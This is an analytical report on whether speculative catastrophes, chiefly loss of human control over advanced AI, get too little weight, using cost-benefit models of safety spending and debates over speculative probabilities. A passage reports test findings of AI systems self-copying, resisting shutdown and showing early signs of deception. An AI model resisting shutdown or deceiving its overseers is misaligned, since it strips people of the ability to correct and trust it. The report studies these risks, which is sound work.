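# Why speculative catastrophes may get too little weight, and whether societies act on them in time

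## The argument and its terms

A speculative catastrophe is a disaster that has never happened, so people must estimate its probability from argument and models instead of counting past cases. The best-known candidate is a loss of human control over machines far more capable than people. For global warming, by contrast, scientists have temperature records that reach back to the nineteenth century and satellite measurements of sea level since 1993. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, reported in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) that the average surface temperature from January to September 2026 was about 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 average. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen 53 per cent since 1750, according to Global Issues' *‘Exceptional’ extreme temperatures to continue into next year, UN reports* (2026).

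Nobody has a comparable series for machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. Nobody has observed this with a superhuman machine. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, concluded in February 2026 that there was too little evidence to determine when or how loss of control might occur.

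Some people who worry about such machines think societies do too little about them. They also think that work on the problem should start early, and that doubt and political habit will hold it back, as they held back action on climate change. Whether this view is right depends partly on what a few of its terms mean.

### Singularity and existential risk

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile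 enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He still thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

The doubtful step is the repeated improvement. If each generation of machines adds half as much capability as the one before, with gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20. If the gains hold steady or grow, there is no such limit. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. He also guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, accepts that self-improvement might meet diminishing returns and stop, but argues that nobody can prudently rule out an explosion.

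Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, attached the word "Singularity" to the idea. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of a singularity in history, but apparently meant ordinary technical progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated greater-than-human intelligence as the essential feature, whether it came from computers, networks, links between people and computers, or biology. He described the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Combining Good's account of the speed of improvement with Vinge's account of the limits of foresight gives a workable definition of a singularity as a point at which machines improve themselves or technology so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events. Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen, for instance if progress in hardware levelled off.

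The term "existential risk" refers to disastrous outcomes, whatever their cause, and a singularity need not lead to one. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss of potential must be permanent, he left out moderate global warming and a world war fought with conventional weapons, from which he thought humanity could recover. A future in which people survive but can never again direct their own affairs might qualify, even if nobody dies. Bostrom's (2013) later definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refers to potential for "desirable" development, so people who disagree about what makes a future good will disagree about some cases, though extinction is the easiest to classify.

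### What "speculative" and "underweighted" mean

In this report, a catastrophe is speculative if it has never happened before and its probability is estimated from arguments and models rather than recorded frequencies. The term describes the state of the evidence, so a speculative catastrophe may be likely or unlikely, near or far. Critics often use the word more broadly, to mean "made up".

A danger can be speculative without being distant or slow. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of those involved feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's scientific work, ordered a study of the question. Later knowledge showed that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time, because people have to decide on what they know. Some dangers that are distant, improbable or slow rest on much firmer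 evidence. Well-tested physics indicates that a brighter Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. A large asteroid strike in any given century is very improbable, but astronomers can estimate the probability. Warming is slow, and instruments record it as it happens.

Neglect is a different matter again, since it describes how much people do about a danger and leaves open whether they should do more. A danger is underweighted when it gets less money, attention or law than its probability, its severity and the chance of reducing it would justify. Economists start from expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. If a measure costs C and lowers by Δp the probability of a disaster that would cost L, it is worth taking when

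Δp × L > C.

Cutting the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand is worth up to a billion dollars. Societies give a danger too little weight when they fail to take measures that would cost less than the expected loss they prevent.

A danger can be neglected without being underweighted. Bostrom mentions a change in the physical vacuum that might start in a remote galaxy and destroy the Earth without warning. Nobody spends money on preventing it, and this is not a mistake, because no known measure would make it less likely. A danger that already receives enormous sums can still be underweighted if further measures would be worth their cost.

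### Four dangers compared

| Danger | Past instance | Basis of the probability | Speed | Speculative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid strike | Yes, before humans existed | Record of impacts, orbital models | Sudden | No |
| Climate change | Already under way | Measurement and physics | Decades | Warming, no; some worst cases, yes |
| Year-2000 computer fault | No | Tests on programs, guesses about knock-on failures | Fixed date | In part |
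| Machine takeover | No | Argument, models, tests on present systems | Unknown | Yes |

No one has seen an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, but smaller impacts are common enough to help scientists estimate how often large ones occur. Bostrom points out that there is no similar evidence for most other serious existential risks. The label "speculative" applies to a particular outcome, not a whole subject. Scientists have measured the warming of the planet, for example, but the claim that warming might cause civilisation to collapse permanently is much more conjectural, and someone who is certain of the warming can reasonably doubt the collapse.

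The year-2000 fault is harder to classify. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would therefore treat 2000 as 1900. Computers had never been through a change of century, so there was no past instance. Engineers could set a machine's clock forward and watch a program fail, but they could not test how thousands of failures at once would affect banks or power supplies. Societies do not appear to have ignored the danger, since governments and companies paid for very large repairs. The date passed with few serious failures, which is what one would expect if the repairs worked, but also if the danger had been small all along.

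Machine takeover meets both conditions for being speculative, though experiments can provide some evidence about it. The *Singapore Consensus* describes recent tests for abilities that might precede a loss of control, such as self-copying without help or resisting shutdown. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that empirical evidence was now appearing, including early signs of deception. Such findings should change a careful person's estimate of the risk, but they do not supply a frequency of takeovers. It still takes argument to get from a model resisting shutdown in a test to humanity being unable to shut down its machines.

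### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument for giving more weight to a machine catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Its probability is not negligible.
2. The stakes are very large.
3. Effort to prevent it is worth more early than late.
4. Doubt and political inertia will delay action.
5. Public pressure will not correct the delay in time.

Even an unlikely catastrophe has a "not negligible" probability if it is likely enough to make some available precaution worth taking. The premise would be false if machine intelligence stopped well short of dangerous levels, or if control turned out to be easy. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected that every such scenario needs a long series of ifs, any one of which may fail. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, quotes him in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections, most of which Yampolskiy rejects. Shermer's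 arithmetic is sound, since five independent steps with an even chance each give about 3 per cent, and five steps at one in ten give one in 100,000. The probability therefore depends heavily on how many steps there really are and whether they are independent. Yampolskiy replies that there are many routes to a dangerous machine, including somebody building one on purpose, and that blocking one route leaves the others open. Expert views on the likelihood of a loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Bostrom is right that a probability may be hard to quantify without being negligible, but that difficulty is no evidence that the probability is large.

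The premise about stakes is the easiest to accept, because the death of everyone now alive would be enough to make it true. Bostrom also counts the people who might live later, at least 10¹⁶ by his most cautious estimate. Someone who gives no weight to possible future people can disregard that figure and still accept the premise. Anyone who denies the premise would have to show that failures of machine control will stay small enough to repair.

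Early effort is worth more only if something useful can be done before the dangerous machines exist, and if the harm from waiting outweighs what we would learn in the meantime. The computer scientist Michael Littman doubts the first condition. He compares designing specific safeguards now to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars, in a remark reproduced in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than the machines themselves. If so, seeming to have plenty of time is no reason to wait. The comparison is also weaker now that researchers have capable systems to experiment on, though it still applies somewhat to safeguards for designs that nobody has yet proposed.

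The claim that societies act too late is about politics, and it holds only if people doubt a danger more than the evidence warrants or governments fail to act even after they accept the danger. Yampolskiy believes that denial of climate change caused dangerous delays and that denial of AI risk could do the same. But he distinguishes denial from scepticism, and concedes that doubt about future superhuman systems counts as scepticism, because nobody can test them yet. So the existence of doubters does little to show that societies act too late, since some of their doubt is a fair response to thin evidence.

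The last premise is a forecast about timing. Public pressure that would work in twenty years is no use if the machines arrive in ten. Vinge was more pessimistic and thought pressure would hardly matter. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the Singularity, he argued, the economic and military advantages of automation would keep the work going somewhere. Bostrom is more hopeful. He suggests that the peace and environmental movements might take up existential risk, and that a major disaster short of extinction might make people take it seriously, though he calls this the worst possible way to do it.

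A reader can accept the claims about probability, stakes and early effort and still reject the two about politics. Such a reader thinks the danger deserves a great deal of work now and will get it. The response to the year-2000 computer fault went roughly that way, helped by a deadline that everyone knew. A reader can also accept the claims about politics and reject the one about probability. If the probability really is negligible, political delay does no harm and saves money. The two groups of claims therefore need separate evidence, because a bad record on climate policy does not make machines more likely to escape control, and no theory of machine intelligence can settle how voters respond to warnings.

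### Where the climate comparison is weak

The political half of the argument relies on an imperfect analogy with climate change. Yampolskiy himself points out that the main difference is speed. He likens global warming to a "soft takeoff", a slow rise in machine ability. In a "hard takeoff", machines would far surpass human level very quickly, which he likens to a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

Speed matters because a slow catastrophe gives people time to learn. Decades of warming have given scientists time to check their models against the weather, and governments time to try a policy and replace it. Bostrom argues that trial and error is unworkable for existential risks, since nobody would be in a position to learn from the error. If a machine catastrophe were abrupt, acting in time would probably be harder than it has been for climate change. Societies were slow to act on warming even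 though they could watch it grow, and an abrupt catastrophe might come without visible signs.

Not everyone expects an AI catastrophe to be abrupt. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which comes suddenly, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms interact and build up until society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh likens the accumulative kind to the slow buildup of greenhouse gases, and for that kind the climate comparison is a good one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds forecasts of a gradual catastrophe rather unlikely because of gaps in their reasoning. The *Singapore Consensus* includes gradual loss of control among its possibilities, alongside accidents and deliberate human decisions. How far climate history is a guide therefore depends on whether an AI catastrophe would be gradual, which is unsettled.

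The two problems also differ in who must act. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole world, while managing the climate may require most industrial nations to act. Giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part, because a single defector could cancel the benefit. That makes the machine problem look harder, but it may be easier in another respect, because limiting a machine that nobody has built takes away nothing people already use, while cutting emissions means replacing fuels that whole economies run on.

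## What a small chance of catastrophe is worth paying to avoid

The rule that a measure is worth taking when Δp × L exceeds C is easy to apply when the loss is money, but calculating L for human lives requires a price per life. Governments already use one, the value of a statistical life, when they regulate transport and pollution. Economists have also used it to estimate what protection against an AI catastrophe might be worth.

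### The price of a small risk

Despite its name, the value of a statistical life is not what anybody would pay to escape certain death. It comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each give $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together give $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Agencies find out what people will pay by asking them, or by looking at choices they have already made, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, as Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

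In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from a value of $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). The payment can reasonably exceed a year's income because it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the payment over that time comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

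This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000 may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a risk of one in 100. Jones's full model allows for this, since each extra dollar of consumption people give up hurts them more than the last.

Jones also compares the figure with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the best amount to give up, and that the pandemic was short.

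### Jones's model of safety spending

People in the model live through one dangerous period, dividing their income between consumption and safety. At the end they either all die, with a probability that depends on what they spent, or live out the rest of their lives. They should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would have done through consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means

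s/(1−s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life in years of consumption).

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a plausible minimum, so that 1 per cent more spending would lower a risk of 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. For the risk itself Jones uses 1 per cent, well below the median answers of 5 or 10 per cent in a survey of AI researchers. Consumption per person in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. Multiplying the three gives

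0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

or a little under 1.8 per cent of income.

The full calculation replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve on which each further dollar buys less safety than the last. At the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1 per cent and arrives after ten years. No amount of money can remove half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, bringing the risk down to 0.75 per cent. People discount the future by 1 per cent a year and give no weight to future generations. On these assumptions the best spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives Jones these results:

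| Change from the baseline | Best spending each year (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5 |

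Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent and varying the other main assumptions about as widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in 33 per cent.

Spending nothing is best when the safety bought by the first dollar is worth less than the consumption it replaces. In Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the baseline case buys safety worth about three dollars. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or worked only a fifth as well, that value would fall to 60 cents and the best spending would be zero. The same would happen if the starting risk were 0.1 per cent. So a reader who thinks the danger is real, but that nobody knows how to reduce it, can accept Jones's method and still oppose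 the spending.

The percentages also seem too high on Jones's own assumptions. If spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, each person gains 0.25 per cent of $10 million, or $25,000, at a cost of about $85,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject that purchase, yet the best spending in the model's baseline is more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade. The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption, which makes the benefit about ten times too large relative to the cost. Jones does spread the $100,000 over the dangerous years in the opening calculation. Doing the same in the model would reduce the best spending at the baseline to zero and lower the average over the simulations.

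Spread over ten years, the rough case's 1.8 per cent becomes about 0.18 per cent of GDP a year, or some $56 billion in the United States. The rough case holds up better under this correction because it assumes that the first dollars are very effective, whereas on the baseline curve they achieve little. The argument for large spending therefore depends less on the value of life, for which official figures differ by a factor of two or three, than on how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk.

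### How much people spend now

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In slides from August 2025, Jones treated spending a third of one per cent of GDP, about $100 billion, as easy to justify. If each of 330 million lives is valued at $10 million, $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.997 per cent.

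Figures for actual spending are patchy. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, counts $266 million directed to reducing AI risk between 2018 and June 2026, about two-thirds of it in the final six months. Ten donors giving at that pace would provide about $3.5 billion a year, a little over 1 per cent of the $310 billion.

AI companies also pay for safety work, but most do not say how much. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an exception. It estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If every developer devoted that share to safety, together they would have to spend about $5 trillion a year on research computing for the safety part to reach $310 billion. For it to reach even the $56 billion of the corrected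 rough case, they would have to spend more than $900 billion. The estimate leaves out salaries and covers only one week at one company, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were considerably off.

Jones gives a reason to expect too little spending on AI safety, though low spending alone does not show that the danger gets too little weight. A company that slows down to work on safety bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit, and its rivals may not slow down. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

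### A list of projects instead of a curve

Shulman and Thornley don't look for the ideal share of GDP. They estimate the cost of a list of measures the US government could take and ask whether the list passes the test that agencies already apply to road safety. The list covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people.

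Shulman and Thornley put the cost of the list below $400 billion over a decade and assume that it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population under 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. Across 330 million Americans, the measures would save at least 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, a low figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit may come only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even without counting future generations or people in other countries.

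Each of these choices is cautious. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the Department of Transportation's main value for a life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they think more realistic.

Most of the money on the list, however, goes to vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring waste water for new germs, while AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. Spending at Jones's rate of 1 per cent of GDP would use that up in under two weeks. The two figures are compatible because Shulman and Thornley include only projects they can name, and for AI they could name little of any size beyond research on controlling and understanding it. Their argument supports a moderate sum for AI now, and could support a very large one only if people find more projects to fund.

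The benefits for AI are also the least certain. The pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only made outbreaks like Covid-19 rarer, and such outbreaks have happened roughly once a century. For the whole list, Shulman and Thornley claim that if we imagine a large set of worlds that fit present evidence, the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it probably is for the list as a whole, but it is a judgement, and there is no comparable historical record for AI on its own.

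*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves some of its existing computing from customers to safety research, with most of the shift coming early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 25 to 14 per cent, or from 75 to 51 per cent if it starts higher. This reallocation removes about a third or more of the risk, while in Jones's baseline spending a full year's GDP removes a quarter. Both results depend on assumptions about how safety research works, and no experimental evidence yet supports one over the other.

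### Counting future generations

Bostrom's argument, unlike those of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley, relies heavily on people who do not yet exist. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. The measure therefore doesn't need to be very likely to work, since almost any reduction in risk, multiplied by so many lives, will outweigh other good causes.

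Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme spending. At $10 million a life, that millionth of a percentage point would be worth a quadrillion dollars, more than 30 times the yearly GDP of the United States. A government that reasoned this way would build sealed colonies underground, pay scientists to give up mildly risky research, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for it, and voters would remove it from office. Without denying that future people matter, Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would consent to policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that it would lower the risk almost as much.

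The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the argument from inside, accepting that future lives count in full. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks what follows if the danger is not only high now but stays high. Suppose each century of human existence has the value v, and humanity faces the same chance r of extinction in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 1−r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1−r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

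v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

This comes to four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand centuries' worth if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises to 1−(1−f)r, and the value of the future becomes v[1−(1−f)r]/r. Subtracting the old value leaves

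v × fr/r = fv.

The value of halving the risk does not depend on r. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth the same as halving a risk of 2 per cent, which is half a century of human life. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel. Even abolishing this century's risk gains no more than v. If people instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, each point is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent.

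Even if the future improves, the argument still fails for anyone who thinks the risk is high. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's risk of 20 per cent by 10 per cent is worth half the value of the present century. Cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every century doesn't help much either, since it is worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

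Thorstad's derivation removes the astronomical multiplier, and with it the claim that a minute reduction in risk must outweigh everything else governments could do. But even a tenth of the value of a century of human life would justify large sums by ordinary standards, and Thorstad allows that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", in which it has acquired dangerous technology but has not yet learned to manage it, and will be much safer afterwards. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to q for good, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

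fv[1−(1−r)ᴺ] + fr(1−r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1−q)/q.

The first part, the gain during the dangerous period, is always less than v. The second is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be very large. With r at 20 per cent and a cut of a tenth, the results are:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
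| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The reply works if the period of danger is short and the safety that follows is nearly complete. A fall in risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent is two-hundredfold, and the lower risk would have to last for thousands of years. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids but do little against a hostile machine that had already taken over the Earth. The hope that humanity will grow wiser is vague. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more exact argument, using an economic model in which rich societies put more and more of their effort into safety until the risk almost vanishes. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. It also assumes that societies divide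 their resources in the best way, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks they give catastrophes too little weight.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that a reliably controlled AI might end the dangerous period by helping people prevent every other disaster. In that case, AI would be the last great risk, and solving the problem of controlling it would be worth many times v. People who expect this have an answer to Thorstad, but their estimate of the stakes then depends on a second forecast about machines nobody has built.

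### When the same method favours taking the risk

Valuing lives does not always lead to caution. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks whether to use a dangerous AI at all. In the simplest version of the model, the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the ratio of the growth to the risk. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption, so by this rule they should still use the AI.

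How soon they reach ten depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income declines. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the value of life rises slowly. Consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and exposes humanity to a 33 per cent chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the benefit declines faster, which they express as a coefficient of risk aversion above 1, the logarithmic value. With a coefficient of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

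In a second version, people take a single gamble, with all the risk at the start. If their utility is close to logarithmic, they should accept up to a 35 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for growth of 10 per cent a year. The limit drops to 4.9 per cent at a coefficient of 2 and to 1.9 per cent at 3. Jones's later summary gives "2% or less" for both coefficients, but that is correct only for 3. Even infinite wealth would barely change these two limits, because people who can already buy everything they want gain little from more money.

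The acceptable risk is much higher if the AI also lengthens life. If it halves ordinary mortality, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent at a coefficient of 2 and 26.5 per cent at 3. People who would refuse a 5 per cent risk to become rich would accept a one-in-four risk to live to 200. The model treats death from cancer and death in a machine takeover as the same loss to the person who dies, so curing cancer can make up for some chance of a takeover.

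Many people would reject that exchange because they think the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones acknowledges that this objection could lower the acceptable risk. Giving more weight to later generations makes people more careful if the AI brings only wealth. But if it also halves mortality, those generations live longer too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. The example depends on AI delivering the longer lives and on people having no other way to get them.

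Safety spending can still be worthwhile when the acceptable risk is high. Someone willing to run a 25 per cent risk for a doubled lifespan would still prefer a 20 per cent risk, and would pay for the reduction. But the promise of cures makes delay harder to justify as a precaution. An AI that halved mortality in Jones's model would save about 0.5 per cent of the population each year, so a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point just to save as many people now alive as would die because of it.

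## Whether a speculative probability can guide a decision

An insurer who gives a driver a 5 per cent chance of an accident this year bases the figure on records showing that about 5,000 of 100,000 similar drivers had accidents last year. No such record exists for the chance that machines will end human life, so an AI researcher who puts it at 5 per cent is expressing how strongly he or she believes it will happen. A government can apply the rule that a measure is worth taking when Δp × L exceeds C to either number, but it is much less clear that it should rely on both.

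Asteroid risk lies somewhere in between, because astronomers extrapolate from the record of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. They use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use this example to show the kind of evidence that estimates of AI extinction risk lack.

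### The case against using the numbers

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, to a theory, or to their own good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI extinction. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as past cases, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids because they are purely physical. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level machine would need by assuming that it matches the brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and the estimate has no bearing on loss of control.

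That leaves judgement, which people usually trust when it comes with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record cannot help here, because it would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does too, but never goes below 1 per cent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

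These figures are so large because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference between them. If both predicted the same events, their scores on ordinary questions would be identical and cancel out. Roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough, of which only about 1,000 would concern events with a probability below 1 per cent. Larger errors can be detected with fewer forecasts. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the true probability were 1 per cent, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Track records can therefore reveal exaggeration if they include enough forecasts of rare events. The more serious difficulty is that they cannot show that skill in forecasting ordinary rare events carries over to extinction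 caused by machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think those who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. They think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to private forecasting, and they favour government policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

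### What doing nothing assumes

One reader replied to the essay that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, makes the related point that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and cannot avoid this when "doing nothing" is one of the options.

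Under the cost-benefit rule, a government that refuses to spend money on reducing a risk because of the cost is still implicitly estimating how much the spending would reduce it. If each of 330 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the loss from extinction is $3.3 quadrillion for the United States alone. A government that refuses on grounds of cost to spend $10 billion on AI safety is therefore acting as if the money would lower the risk by less than about three in a million. It may be right, particularly if nobody knows how to spend the money well.

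This calculation uses the reduction in risk, which is harder to estimate than the risk itself. Another reader of the essay pointed out that the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody acts is easy to define, and that climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may or may not be assuming that this work continues, and the figure does not show how much any extra measure would change the risk.

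When forecasters disagree, a decision-maker also has to combine their numbers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project among 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent. Someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right still gets a weighted average of about 2 per cent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and argues that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

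Bates is right that a high average can conceal a much lower typical case, but the average is the relevant number for a decision about expected loss. People insure houses that will probably never burn down for the same reason. Averaging still has a weakness, because it gives great influence to whoever names the highest figure. If a decision-maker gives 10 per cent of the weight to someone who is certain of doom, the average cannot fall below 10 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on whose opinions the decision-maker counts, which no calculation can settle.

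### A low bar for a large disaster

Price thinks that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This follows from the cost-benefit rule. If a precaution costs the same and removes the same fraction of the risk, a loss a thousand times as large justifies it at a probability a thousand times lower.

Hospitals and courts already decide how much evidence to require by considering which mistake would do more harm. An emergency department treats many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one may be fatal. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

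The main example in Price is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather and argued for hours against the launch. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had enough launches to calculate a reliable frequency. By the end of the programme, two of the 135 shuttle missions had ended in the loss of the shuttle, so the engineers' estimate was far closer.

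The Challenger case shows that an informed judgement can be worth acting on before there is a good record. It helps less in deciding whom to believe about AI. The Thiokol engineers knew the seals they warned about, whereas nobody has built a superintelligent machine, and Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides. People also remember Challenger because the warning came true, and would have less reason to remember engineers whose fears were not realised.

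Price uses the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. The comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases may accept a much larger risk, as Jones's calculations showed.

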